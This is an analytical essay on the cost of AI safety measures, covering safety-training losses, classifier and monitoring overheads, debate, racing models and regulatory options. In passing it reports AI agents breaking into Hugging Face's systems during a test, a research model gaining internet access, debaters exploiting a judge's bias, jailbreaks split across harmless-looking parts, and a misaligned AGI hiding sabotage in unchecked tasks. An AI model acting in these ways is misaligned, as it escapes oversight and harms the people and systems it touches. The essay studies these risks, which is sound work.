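Leike also separated performance taxes from development cost and from the time needed to get an aligned model ready for use. By his rough guess, aligning InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, had cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. The process took about nine months the first time, but by 2022 he thought OpenAI could do it in three because it could reuse the code and data.

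The alignment tax has two possible extremes, and markovial and Dakara expect the truth to lie somewhere between them. If the tax were zero, there would be no reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other extreme, alignment would destroy all of a system's performance, and developers could choose only between an unaligned AI and no useful AI.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is credited with distinguishing two responses to the alignment tax. One is to find the will to pay it, so that firms and governments accept the extra cost and don't deploy a system until it is aligned. The other is to lower the tax, either by advancing algorithms that are easier to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align. Implementation proposals address the will to pay, while lowering the tax is mostly a matter of designing better control proposals.

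### Safety tax functions

The safety tax may change as AI becomes more capable. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt therefore describes it as a function that gives the safety spending needed at each level of capability, as a fraction of capability spending. He counts all the money or labour spent so far on research and on applying its results.

Some dangers have a lasting solution. Error-correcting codes, for example, let engineers handle noisy signals with little effort from then on. Other dangers are more like those in computer security, where each advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings that defenders have to deal with. This table compares the two kinds, using made-up units.

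| Spent on capability | Safety spending needed if the problem is solved once | Tax | Safety spending needed for a permanent charge | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 20 | 20% |
| 200 | 80 | 40% | 40 | 20% |
| 400 | 80 | 20% | 80 | 20% |
| 800 | 80 | 10% | 160 | 20% |
| 1,600 | 80 | 5% | 320 | 20% |

The permanent tax adds up to four times as much, but developers might find it easier to sustain. If they were willing to accept a 20% tax at every stage, they would always be safe from the second danger, but would fall well short of the 40% tax that the first requires at its peak.

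How suddenly the tax rises and how long it stays high matter as well as the height of its peak. Between the first two rows, developers have to spend 70 units on safety while spending another 100 on capability, whereas the first 100 required only 10. Such a sudden rise might leave too little time to find the money or train the researchers. Every developer also has to resist the temptation to skip the safeguard for as long as the tax stays high.

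Real problems can have features of both, for example by requiring a major breakthrough and then smaller running costs. Cotton-Barratt also notes that safety is a matter of degree, so each level of acceptable risk has its own curve. He expects the tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If he is right, the current cost of safeguards may be little help in predicting their cost when they matter most.

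### Capability lost to safety training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They took s1.1-32B, which had already been trained to reason, and trained it on 1,000 examples of harmful questions with safe responses. One set, SafeChain, contained long reasoning, while the other, DirectRefusal, contained a short stock thought followed by a refusal. They then measured the model's accuracy on three math and science tests and counted its harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

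| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After reasoning training and DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's accuracy by more than its reasoning training had raised it. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so a developer who looked only at the computing bill would have missed the loss of accuracy, which was almost the entire drawback.

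Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training, but their other results suggest it is less regular. SafeChain lowered a second model's score on the science test by only one percentage point, although it also did less to make that model safe. A third model lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Newer methods reduce the loss of general abilities. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) cites one that removes the part of each safety update that would interfere with those abilities, with losses of less than 1% on most tests and at most 2.67% on mathematics and coding. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive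 Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that the mitigations it covered still left a slight loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews a wider range of evidence and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

That seems the right lesson, but most of this work is about getting models to refuse harmful requests. It doesn't measure what it would cost to train an AGI to have no hidden aims.

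### The cost of screening and monitoring

Developers also use classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two versions of a system meant mainly to stop people getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The second version is harder to jailbreak, adds about 1% to computing costs, and refuses one harmless request in 2,000.

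Most of the saving comes from checking in stages. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe an intermediate design in which a small classifier checks everything and passes about 10% of conversations to one that costs three times as much. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per conversation, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units,

and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of it. In the final design, an even cheaper check, which reuses calculations that the main model has already done, replaces the small classifier.

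An average refusal rate can hide much higher rates for particular users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% from a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes. Models' own refusals also vary widely. In tests with biological sequences, *BioFirewall* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the harmless ones and Claude Opus 4.8 with only 6.6%, though they refused similar shares of the toxins. A developer whose customers are mostly biologists would care far more about those rates than about an average over all traffic.

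Monitoring an AI for misbehaviour appears to take more computing than screening users' requests. In July 2026, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, even though this system also starts with a check that uses little computing and examines further only what looks suspicious. The figure varies a lot between workloads.

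OpenAI has also published some figures for delay. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it held back a larger training run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller ones in September. It paused training again that month after a research model gained limited internet access, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October.

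Scher and colleagues estimate the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at around six months, so a two-week pause would use up about 8% of it. Other American laboratories may be much closer behind the leader. Developers are wary of promising such delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that Anthropic had committed to pausing training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew the commitment in February 2026.

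### Confining the cost to the riskiest tasks

An expensive safeguard might be affordable if developers used it only where a mistake could be catastrophic. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that the usual objection to such safeguards, that cheaper rivals will undercut anyone who uses them, assumes that developers pay the tax on everything an AI does. If a safeguard multiplies the cost of a task by m and applies to a fraction f of equally sized tasks, the total cost rises by

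f × (m − 1).

Spending 20 times as much on 1% of tasks adds 19% to the total cost (0.01 × 19). If 1,000 tasks normally cost $1 each, ten of them would now cost $20 each, and the total would rise from $1,000 to $1,190. Gooen gives the example of spending 100 times as much on 0.1% of tasks, which adds about 10%. The money might pay for extra checks while the AI works, or for a different model that developers have vetted more thoroughly.

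But the tasks may not be the same size. Gooen's examples of critical work include two large jobs, developing frontier language models and migrating a major company's database. If each of the ten risky tasks were ten times the size of an ordinary one, the total would rise from $1,090 to $2,990, an increase of 174%.

The argument also depends on being able to tell which tasks are risky. Suppose a screening program catches 95% of the risky tasks but wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Out of 1,000 equally sized tasks, it would send about 59 for the expensive treatment, and the tax would be 112% instead of 19%. Keeping the tax near 20% would require a program that wrongly flags only about one ordinary task in a thousand. A much higher rate of false alarms is acceptable for Anthropic's classifiers because their second check is much cheaper.

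Missed tasks are worse because they never get the treatment. As *Exstill* (2026) points out, when classifiers work in stages, the strong classifier checks only what the first one flags. If the first misses a fifth of the dangerous cases, the system can't catch more than 80%, however good the second is. Some dangers are also spread across several tasks. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question among the functions of a program, so that each part looked harmless, and had the model piece it together. A misaligned AGI could similarly spread sabotage over many routine jobs.

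Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was the internal use of its frontier models and their largest reinforcement learning runs. Afterwards, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and later for every use of Astra with tools. This change shows that a developer can limit monitoring too narrowly, though one company's experience doesn't show that risk can never be concentrated in a few kinds of work.

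Gooen's second suggestion relies less on prediction. Companies give a few trusted people access to the bank account and make everyone else send requests, instead of trying to guess which employees might steal. Developers could likewise give only the expensive, well-vetted agents access to a critical system. A cheap agent then couldn't do much damage there, even if someone had misjudged its task. This works only as long as the barriers hold, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face got past theirs.

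Gooen accepts that the argument would fail if risk were spread too widely across tasks, but doesn't expect that to happen given decent effort. This expectation seems plausible for damage to a known database or power grid, but much less certain for an AGI that is looking for tasks nobody checks.

### What debate would cost

To assess training competitiveness, Hubinger compares debate to the way AI systems learned to play Go and StarCraft by competing against themselves. That method worked very well, but a computer can score a game of Go instantly, whereas a person has to judge a debate. If training took 100,000 debates and each took an hour to judge, the judging would take 100,000 hours, or 50 people working full-time for a year. A developer could train a model to imitate the judges and have people check only 1% of the debates, which would reduce the human judging to 1,000 hours. Hubinger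 warns that the imitation model could create its own safety problems, and Kenton and colleagues trained debaters that exploited an AI judge's bias toward long critiques.

Debate looks better on performance competitiveness, at least in theory. Hubinger cites a proof about sufficiently strong debaters who can cross-examine each other. They could convince a judge with modest computing power of the answer to any problem in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponentially long proofs. Some rival proposals reach only NP, where the proofs must be short enough to check quickly. But the result assumes arbitrarily strong debaters, and Hubinger admits that the difference may hardly matter for real ones.

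On the maths problems in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, debate did about two percentage points better than training on the judge's unaided verdicts, so by that comparison its performance tax was negative. It did 2.6 points worse than using an answer key, but debate is meant for questions where nobody has one.

Debate also requires extra computing after training. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, debates continue for as long as the system is in use, but the system only does research inside one AI company. If that research took 5% of the company's computing and debate made it use five times as much, the company's total computing use would rise by 0.05 × 4 = 20%.

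This average could be misleading, because a laboratory relies on AI research to stay ahead of its rivals. A fivefold cost in that research could use up its lead even if the company could easily afford it. Leike thought that lost performance would matter less for AI systems doing alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. Delay would still matter, because developers would have to hold back the rest of AI while they waited for slow alignment research.

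### Safeguards that pay for themselves

Developers would need little outside pressure to adopt a safeguard with a negative tax, which may bias people towards believing that many safeguards have one. Alignment training has sometimes raised models' scores on standard tests. SafeChain reported that training on its dataset improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found that training on a subset of the same data made reasoning worse.

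Young's theory explains how both outcomes are possible. It treats safety and a capability as two directions in the space of a model's internal states, with an angle α between them, and defines the tax rate as

τ = cos²α.

If training can move the model a distance B, the largest gain in safety that leaves the capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ). At 90°, the tax rate τ is zero and all of B can go into safety. At 60°, τ is 0.25, and 87% of the possible gain can still be made without changing the capability.

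The tax rate τ measures how closely safety and capability are connected, but because it is a squared cosine, it doesn't show whether the connection helps. When τ is 1, capability falls as safety rises if the two directions are opposite, and both rise together if the directions coincide. Young's claim that any gain in safety then requires a loss of capability is true only in the first case, so a developer also needs to know the cosine's sign. Young does allow for a negative tax elsewhere in the paper.

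The theory also predicts that any accidental overlap between safety and unrelated capabilities will shrink as models get larger, as long as the number of capabilities grows more slowly than the models do. Researchers could test this by plotting the tax on each task against model size. If the tax levelled off above zero, that would suggest a real conflict between safety and that task.

Developers' own claims are hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But Astra is more capable overall, so the comparison doesn't show that its safety training had no drawbacks. Anthropic's second set of classifiers costs less and works better than the first, but it still costs more than using none.

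A safeguard can also make up for its overhead by preventing a damaging accident. OpenAI believes, from tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. Preventing the incident would have spared OpenAI at least some of the delay. But suppose a developer monitors all its computing at a 20% overhead, and an accident would stop all its work for two weeks, or 3.8% of a year. Monitoring would have to prevent more than five such accidents a year to make up for the time lost to overhead.

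The comparison is crude because OpenAI paused only some of its work and monitors only some of its computing. It also leaves out the harm to Hugging Face. Harm to outsiders is a good reason to want the safeguard used, but the developer will count it only if someone makes the developer pay for it or the developer cares about it anyway.

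## Designing a plan to get a control proposal adopted

A developer that pays the whole cost of a safeguard but bears only part of the harm it prevents will tend to underuse it. An implementation proposal has to change that decision for every developer whose system could cause the harm. To design one, we need to know who those developers are, what they would gain by refusing the safeguard, how much pressure would outweigh that gain, and who could apply it.

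### Who has to adopt it

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. A plan that needed all 72 to cooperate would have almost no chance of succeeding. But only a few developers at a time can train the most capable systems, so a plan can start with them and add others as they catch up.

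| Adopter | Why it might refuse | What could influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratories | The safeguard might cost them their lead. | Laws, customers, staff, agreements with rivals |
| Laboratories close behind | Skipping the safeguard might be the quickest way to catch up. | The same rules, starting on the same date |
| States with their own projects | They may fear a rival state more than an accident, and can work in secret. | Treaties and inspections |
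| Lone programmers | Nobody is watching them. | Limits on access to chips, and safeguards in the models they build on |

How much a trailing developer matters depends partly on how hostile it is to the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over a risky technology. If the trailing state isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, it doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A very hostile state is more worrying, and in such rivalries a wider gap between the two raises the risk instead of lowering it.

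Some organisations belong in the plan even though they will never use the safeguard themselves. For example, a chip maker can refuse to sell to a laboratory that won't train its systems by debate.

### A race in which precautions cost points

The best-known model of why developers skimp on safety comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It has five rules:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ.
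2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first AI.
4. That AI is a success with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

We can think of s as how fully a team uses a control proposal. If µ is high, talent and resources mostly decide the race. If µ is low, a team can easily overtake a better one by cutting corners. An enmity of 1 means a team would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

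Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same s. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, because either AI would succeed with probability s and the team's own success is worth e more. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made disaster more likely by ε. It has no reason to change s when the gain equals the loss:

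se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the table, x is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the next team. The formulas for disaster apply when µ is low enough that no winner takes full precautions.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
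| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) |

For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and µ and e are both 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. The stronger team wins by 0.4 to 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team knows its own capability, they choose 0.45 and 0.30. The stronger team still wins, but the chance of disaster rises to 55%.

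If each team knows both capabilities, the stronger team chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The weaker team could score 0.6 by abandoning all precautions. The stronger team also scores 0.6 at a safety level of 0.3, so it would risk losing if it were any safer.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Race | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
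|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity halved to 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ doubled to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Both teams would be better off if neither raced. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for what each team can expect from the race. In the top row, when everyone's capability is known, each team can expect 1/6, whereas each could expect 1/2 if both took full precautions. Neither team can reach 1/2 alone, because a team that takes full precautions will lose to one that takes none.

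Armstrong and colleagues thought that people could do little about µ, except perhaps steer research towards approaches that don't reward risk-taking. A control proposal that puts teams at less of a disadvantage has the same effect as raising µ. If full precautions lowered a team's score by half as much, the score would be c − s/2. This ranks teams in the same order as 2c − s, so halving the disadvantage is equivalent to doubling µ. In the table, this lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 33% when teams know their own capabilities.

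### What rivals should know about each other

In every race in the table, ignorance is safest, which would be an argument for secrecy. The result depends on two assumptions that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced. One is that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the leader's chance of winning is

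1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50.

They found that decisive races are generally more dangerous, because a small advantage is then worth a large risk. Letting each state see the other's capability adds danger only when the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, this happens when m is above 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In less decisive races, openness reduces the danger because a state that is far behind can see that cutting corners is pointless.

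The other assumption is that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are also dangerous, each state takes fewer precautions because, like a polluter, it gets less of the benefit from its own care.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the harm secrecy can do. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. This fits the model, but there have been few such races, and the paper uses only one example for each combination of openness and gap. In a summary of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their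 own.

Both models also have teams choose their safety level once, without being able to respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. What counts as a safe level of capability rises steadily as safety research advances. If the more advanced firm goes beyond that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The outcome depends on how large the risk is:

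- When it is low, both firms race.
- When it is intermediate, they may race or hold back together, depending on what each expects of the other.
- When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back without any government making them.

In this model, secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The model seems a better guide than the one-off race, since real developers can watch and respond to one another. However, it still assumes that there are only two firms and that both know how large the risk is.

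An implementation proposal might achieve most in the intermediate case, because a credible plan could persuade each firm that the other will hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models states considering a ban on superintelligence, finds that a smaller advantage for the winner and moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence also make a joint pause easier to sustain.

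People may respond to risk less than these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Players were expected to choose differently at higher and lower levels of risk, but the data didn't support this, nor did they show that players' attitudes to risk affected their choices. Players seemed to respond more to how their opponent behaved and to the fear of falling behind. A game can't reproduce the stakes of AGI, but the result is some reason to doubt that better knowledge of the danger would be enough to slow a race.

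An implementation proposal for debate can avoid most of the dispute about secrecy, because developers can show that they use debate without revealing how capable their AI systems are. The theoretical models predict different effects from revealing capabilities, but none of them supports hiding precautions.

### Berg's trade-off

According to Berg, the less a control proposal disturbs business as usual, the less outside pressure it needs, but the harder it probably is to design.

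Adding a fine to the racing model puts numbers on this. Suppose that teams don't know anyone's capability, and that full precautions cost k points instead of one. Suppose also that a team expects to pay a fine of F for each unit of safety it drops, where winning with a safe AI is worth 1. If every team is taking full precautions, none gains by dropping them as long as

F ≥ ke/µ − 1/n.

With two teams, and with e and µ both equal to 1, the results are:

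| Cost of full precautions | Expected fine needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

If the safeguard stays at its full cost, the expected fine has to be half the value of winning. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the fine itself has to equal the whole value of winning. No regulator is likely to impose a fine that large on a company that expects AGI to make it the richest in the world. Reducing the safeguard's cost looks more promising, since cutting it by a quarter halves the required fine and cutting it by half removes the need for one.

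Reducing enmity has the same effect as reducing cost, because the formula multiplies e by k. Armstrong's team suggests building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Firms could also agree in advance to share the profits of AGI, so that losing the race would matter less.

These figures depend on the values chosen for µ and e, which nobody can measure. They also hold only if a team understands the risk it is taking. A developer that thinks AGI is harmless will see no benefit in precautions, so getting it to take them will require a larger fine or a cheaper safeguard. To address this, Berg proposes the awareness campaign that he wants researchers to help with.

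### What happened to the climate pledges

Berg's model for such a campaign was climate change, which went from an obscure scientific concern to one of the main issues in politics within about thirty years. In 2022, he thought almost every major player was willing to help, which he admitted was surprising from a game theory perspective. One of his examples was The Climate Pledge, whose signatories promise to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040.

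Companies have continued to sign. *Amazon's Climate solutions* page lists more than 690 that have joined Amazon in the pledge. But some of the largest technology companies now emit much more than they did when they made their climate promises:

- **Amazon** emitted 80.8 million metric tons of greenhouse gases in 2025, up from 69.5 million in 2024. McDonnell (2026), in *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says*, reports that emissions per dollar of revenue also rose, from 109 to 113 grams, so the company's growth doesn't explain the whole increase.
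- **Google** promised to halve its emissions by 2030. By 2025 they were 82% higher than in 2019, according to AFP's *AI Race Weakens Climate Pledges At Google, Amazon* (2026). Amazon's rose by 58% over the same period.
- **Microsoft** reported a 25% rise for 2025, according to Supply Chain Dive.
- **Meta** was reconsidering its 2030 climate goal in November 2026, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar*.

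The main reason is the construction of data centres for AI. The companies pursued a large commercial opportunity and let their climate goals slip. AGI developers would face the same temptation, with more to gain.

Even so, the pledges may have been useful. Amazon says it still intends to meet its 2040 target, and its emissions might have been even higher without one. But a company that falls behind on its emissions has years to catch up, while a developer that runs a dangerous AGI without a safeguard may not get another chance. The developer's promise therefore needs to take effect before the system runs.

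The energy figures also suggest that making safeguards cheap, as Berg advises, may not be enough to get them adopted. Most power-company executives agree that solar panels with batteries are the cheapest and fastest new source of electricity to build, yet most data centres still run on natural gas. McDonnell attributes this partly to companies' doubts about whether renewables can supply enough power, and partly to delays in getting permits and grid connections. Similar problems can hold up a cheap safeguard. Debate, for instance, needs many good judges, and a laboratory in a hurry won't wait for someone to train them.

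### Voluntary commitments by AI companies

AI companies' promises have also weakened under competition. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training. In the racing model, when teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. This suggests that an unconditional promise becomes harder to keep as rivals get closer.

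OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were short and followed incidents with its own models, which suggests that a developer will slow down on its own when the danger is obvious. A plan for AGI can't depend on a warning arriving in time.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

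That month, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the four layers of oversight each company is to have: internal controls, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

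Gan, an economist, built a model to estimate how much this omission matters. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing to spend on making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time, but may cost a laboratory the commercial prize. Gan measures the danger by the cumulative hazard H, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole race. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − exp(−H). A racing laboratory accepts a month's delay only if it lowers H by at least

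Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 0.0075 + 0.075 ≈ 0.083.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving early helps a laboratory win the prize, and π is the prize's share of what is at stake. Lowering H by 0.083 would reduce a 75% chance of catastrophe to about 73%. If a rule bound all three laboratories equally, none would lose the prize by delaying, and lowering H by 0.0025 would be enough.

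| What the laboratories do | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 6% |
| All race, but spend 25% of their computing on safety instead of 5% | 54% |
| All follow a common rule and spend 25% on safety | 4% |

One laboratory acting alone achieves about a quarter of what the common rule would. Its rivals slow down, but only by cutting the share of their computing used for capabilities from 50% to 35%.

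The case where everyone races but spends more on safety is closest to a widely used control proposal. The extra spending helps a good deal, but the laboratories respond by racing harder because speed has become less dangerous. When Gan made safety research more productive instead, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the benefit. A control proposal's effect on the world may therefore be smaller than its effect on one system.

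Gan didn't measure any of these probabilities. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the laboratories would race at an assumed speed. With a 25% chance of catastrophe from racing, the required reduction in H falls from 0.083 to 0.017. That is still about seven times what the common rule requires, so the direction of the result seems more trustworthy than its size.

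Companies that agree on a common rule among themselves might break competition law. Gan notes that US authorities judge agreements on technical standards case by case, and that an agreement about safety or the pace of research differs from one about prices. A government could remove the doubt by making the rule itself.

### Whether a law could be enforced

Berg at first called an international law against unsafeguarded AGI "totally unenforceable". He thought stopping every individual from running unregulated code would require draconian oversight that was politically inconceivable, especially in Western democracies. He also expected legislators to be too slow to keep up with AGI.

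A commenter on his post called this a dangerous way to talk because it gives people an excuse to stay out of politics. The commenter pointed out that, to protect the music and film industries, governments had spent decades trying to stop people from copying particular strings of bits, and concluded that oversight of what people do with their own computers was clearly conceivable.

Berg agreed and revised the post to say that the law would be extremely hard to enforce and that the necessary oversight would be politically fraught. But he noted that anyone can still download almost any film for free, so copyright shows only that governments will attempt this kind of enforcement, not that it succeeds.

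Copyright is an imperfect comparison. Training a frontier model is much easier for inspectors to detect than copying a film, because it takes a data centre full of specialised chips rather than a laptop. However, the film industry survives if most people pay, whereas a single AGI without safeguards might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A law could therefore work quite well against large companies but fail against a lone programmer, if it ever becomes possible for one person to build an AGI.

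Berg also argued that a law can be worth passing even if it is hard to enforce, because most people would rather not break the law even when they are unlikely to be caught. This matters in a large laboratory, where skipping a required safeguard needs the cooperation of many employees.

The European Union's AI Act is already a law of this general kind. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover and to have a model withdrawn from the market. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

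Neither law requires debate or any other particular training method. This partly addresses Berg's worry about slow legislators, because developers can adopt better safeguards without waiting for a new law. But they can also choose weak safeguards if the regulator can't tell them from strong ones. A fine of 3% of turnover is far below half the value of winning a race to AGI. The power to withdraw a model is a much stronger incentive, because withdrawal takes away what the developer hoped to gain.

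### Putting development in one project

A government could also merge the leading laboratories into a single project, so that one decision would be enough to get a control proposal used. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, since having fewer teams lowers the risk in most versions of their model. In Gan's formula, the competition term disappears when there is only one laboratory.

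*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* describes how the US government might centralise AGI development. The Defense Production Act lets the government control the supply of essential materials and require companies to accept defence contracts. It could perhaps use these powers to take over the computing that frontier training needs, without formally nationalising any company. People disagree about whether it could do so in practice, especially without Congress or the courts. One argument for centralising is that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models.

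Several of the report's proposed safety features would help to get a control proposal used:

- Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or block the training of new models.
- Development would stop at set checkpoints until the project had made a positive case that it was safe to continue.
- Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.
- Staff could raise safety concerns through a formal process that had to resolve them, with a representative to protect their anonymity.
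- Urgent warnings would go straight to the top, as in the CRITIC system for US intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The report takes no position on whether centralising is a good idea. The main danger is that a government would probably start such a project to beat a rival state. The race between companies would then become a race between countries, with fewer teams but more enmity. In the table of races above, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when there are two teams that know each other's capabilities. Adding three more teams when enmity is already 1 raises the chance by less.

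Mistakes also do more harm when there is only one project. If its leaders reject debate, or adopt a version that doesn't work, no other domestic laboratory will be using something better. The report suggests giving each approach to alignment its own team, which would reduce this problem as long as the leaders were willing to change course.

### An outline plan for debate

The evidence on debate doesn't yet justify requiring every AGI developer to use it. An implementation proposal could therefore begin with trials and make debate compulsory only if they succeed. Such a proposal might look like this.

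**Adopters.** The plan would first cover companies that use their most capable models to do AI research, the setting Buhl and colleagues examined. The five AI developers that signed the White House accord are an obvious starting point. Other companies would join when their models reached the same level of capability, which the regulator would review every year. Covering state projects and foreign companies would require an international agreement.

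During the trials, companies would use debate on research questions whose answers people can check, and publish the results, including failures. If debate worked, companies would then have to use it before relying on a model's research. The rules would have to specify how accurate the judges must be, how long critiques can be, and when a new model or judge must be tested again. A company could use a different safeguard if it showed that the safeguard prevented sabotage at least as well as debate.

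To give companies more incentive to comply, the first aim would be to lower the cost. Companies could share trained judges and test questions, which would also keep a shortage of judges from delaying everyone. The duty would start on the same day for all companies, so that none fell behind the others by complying.

The penalty for skipping debate would be a ban on using the model for research. Unlike a fine, this takes away the time that the company hoped to gain. If skipping debate saves D months and inspectors catch a violation with probability p, the ban has to last longer than

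D / p months.

For example, if debate would have delayed the company by one month and inspectors catch half of all violations, the ban must last more than two months. If they catch only a quarter, it must last more than four months.

To prove compliance, each company would keep records of its debates, its judges' test results and every use of research that had failed the check. It would show these to an outside inspector, who would report whether the company had complied, without revealing what its models could do.

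The plan is weakest against a company or state that believes it is about to win the race to AGI. A ban on research doesn't deter a developer that expects to have AGI before the inspectors arrive. The ban would therefore have to be in force well before any developer was that close, while the companies still thought they might lose.

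## Checking that an adopted proposal is carried out as specified

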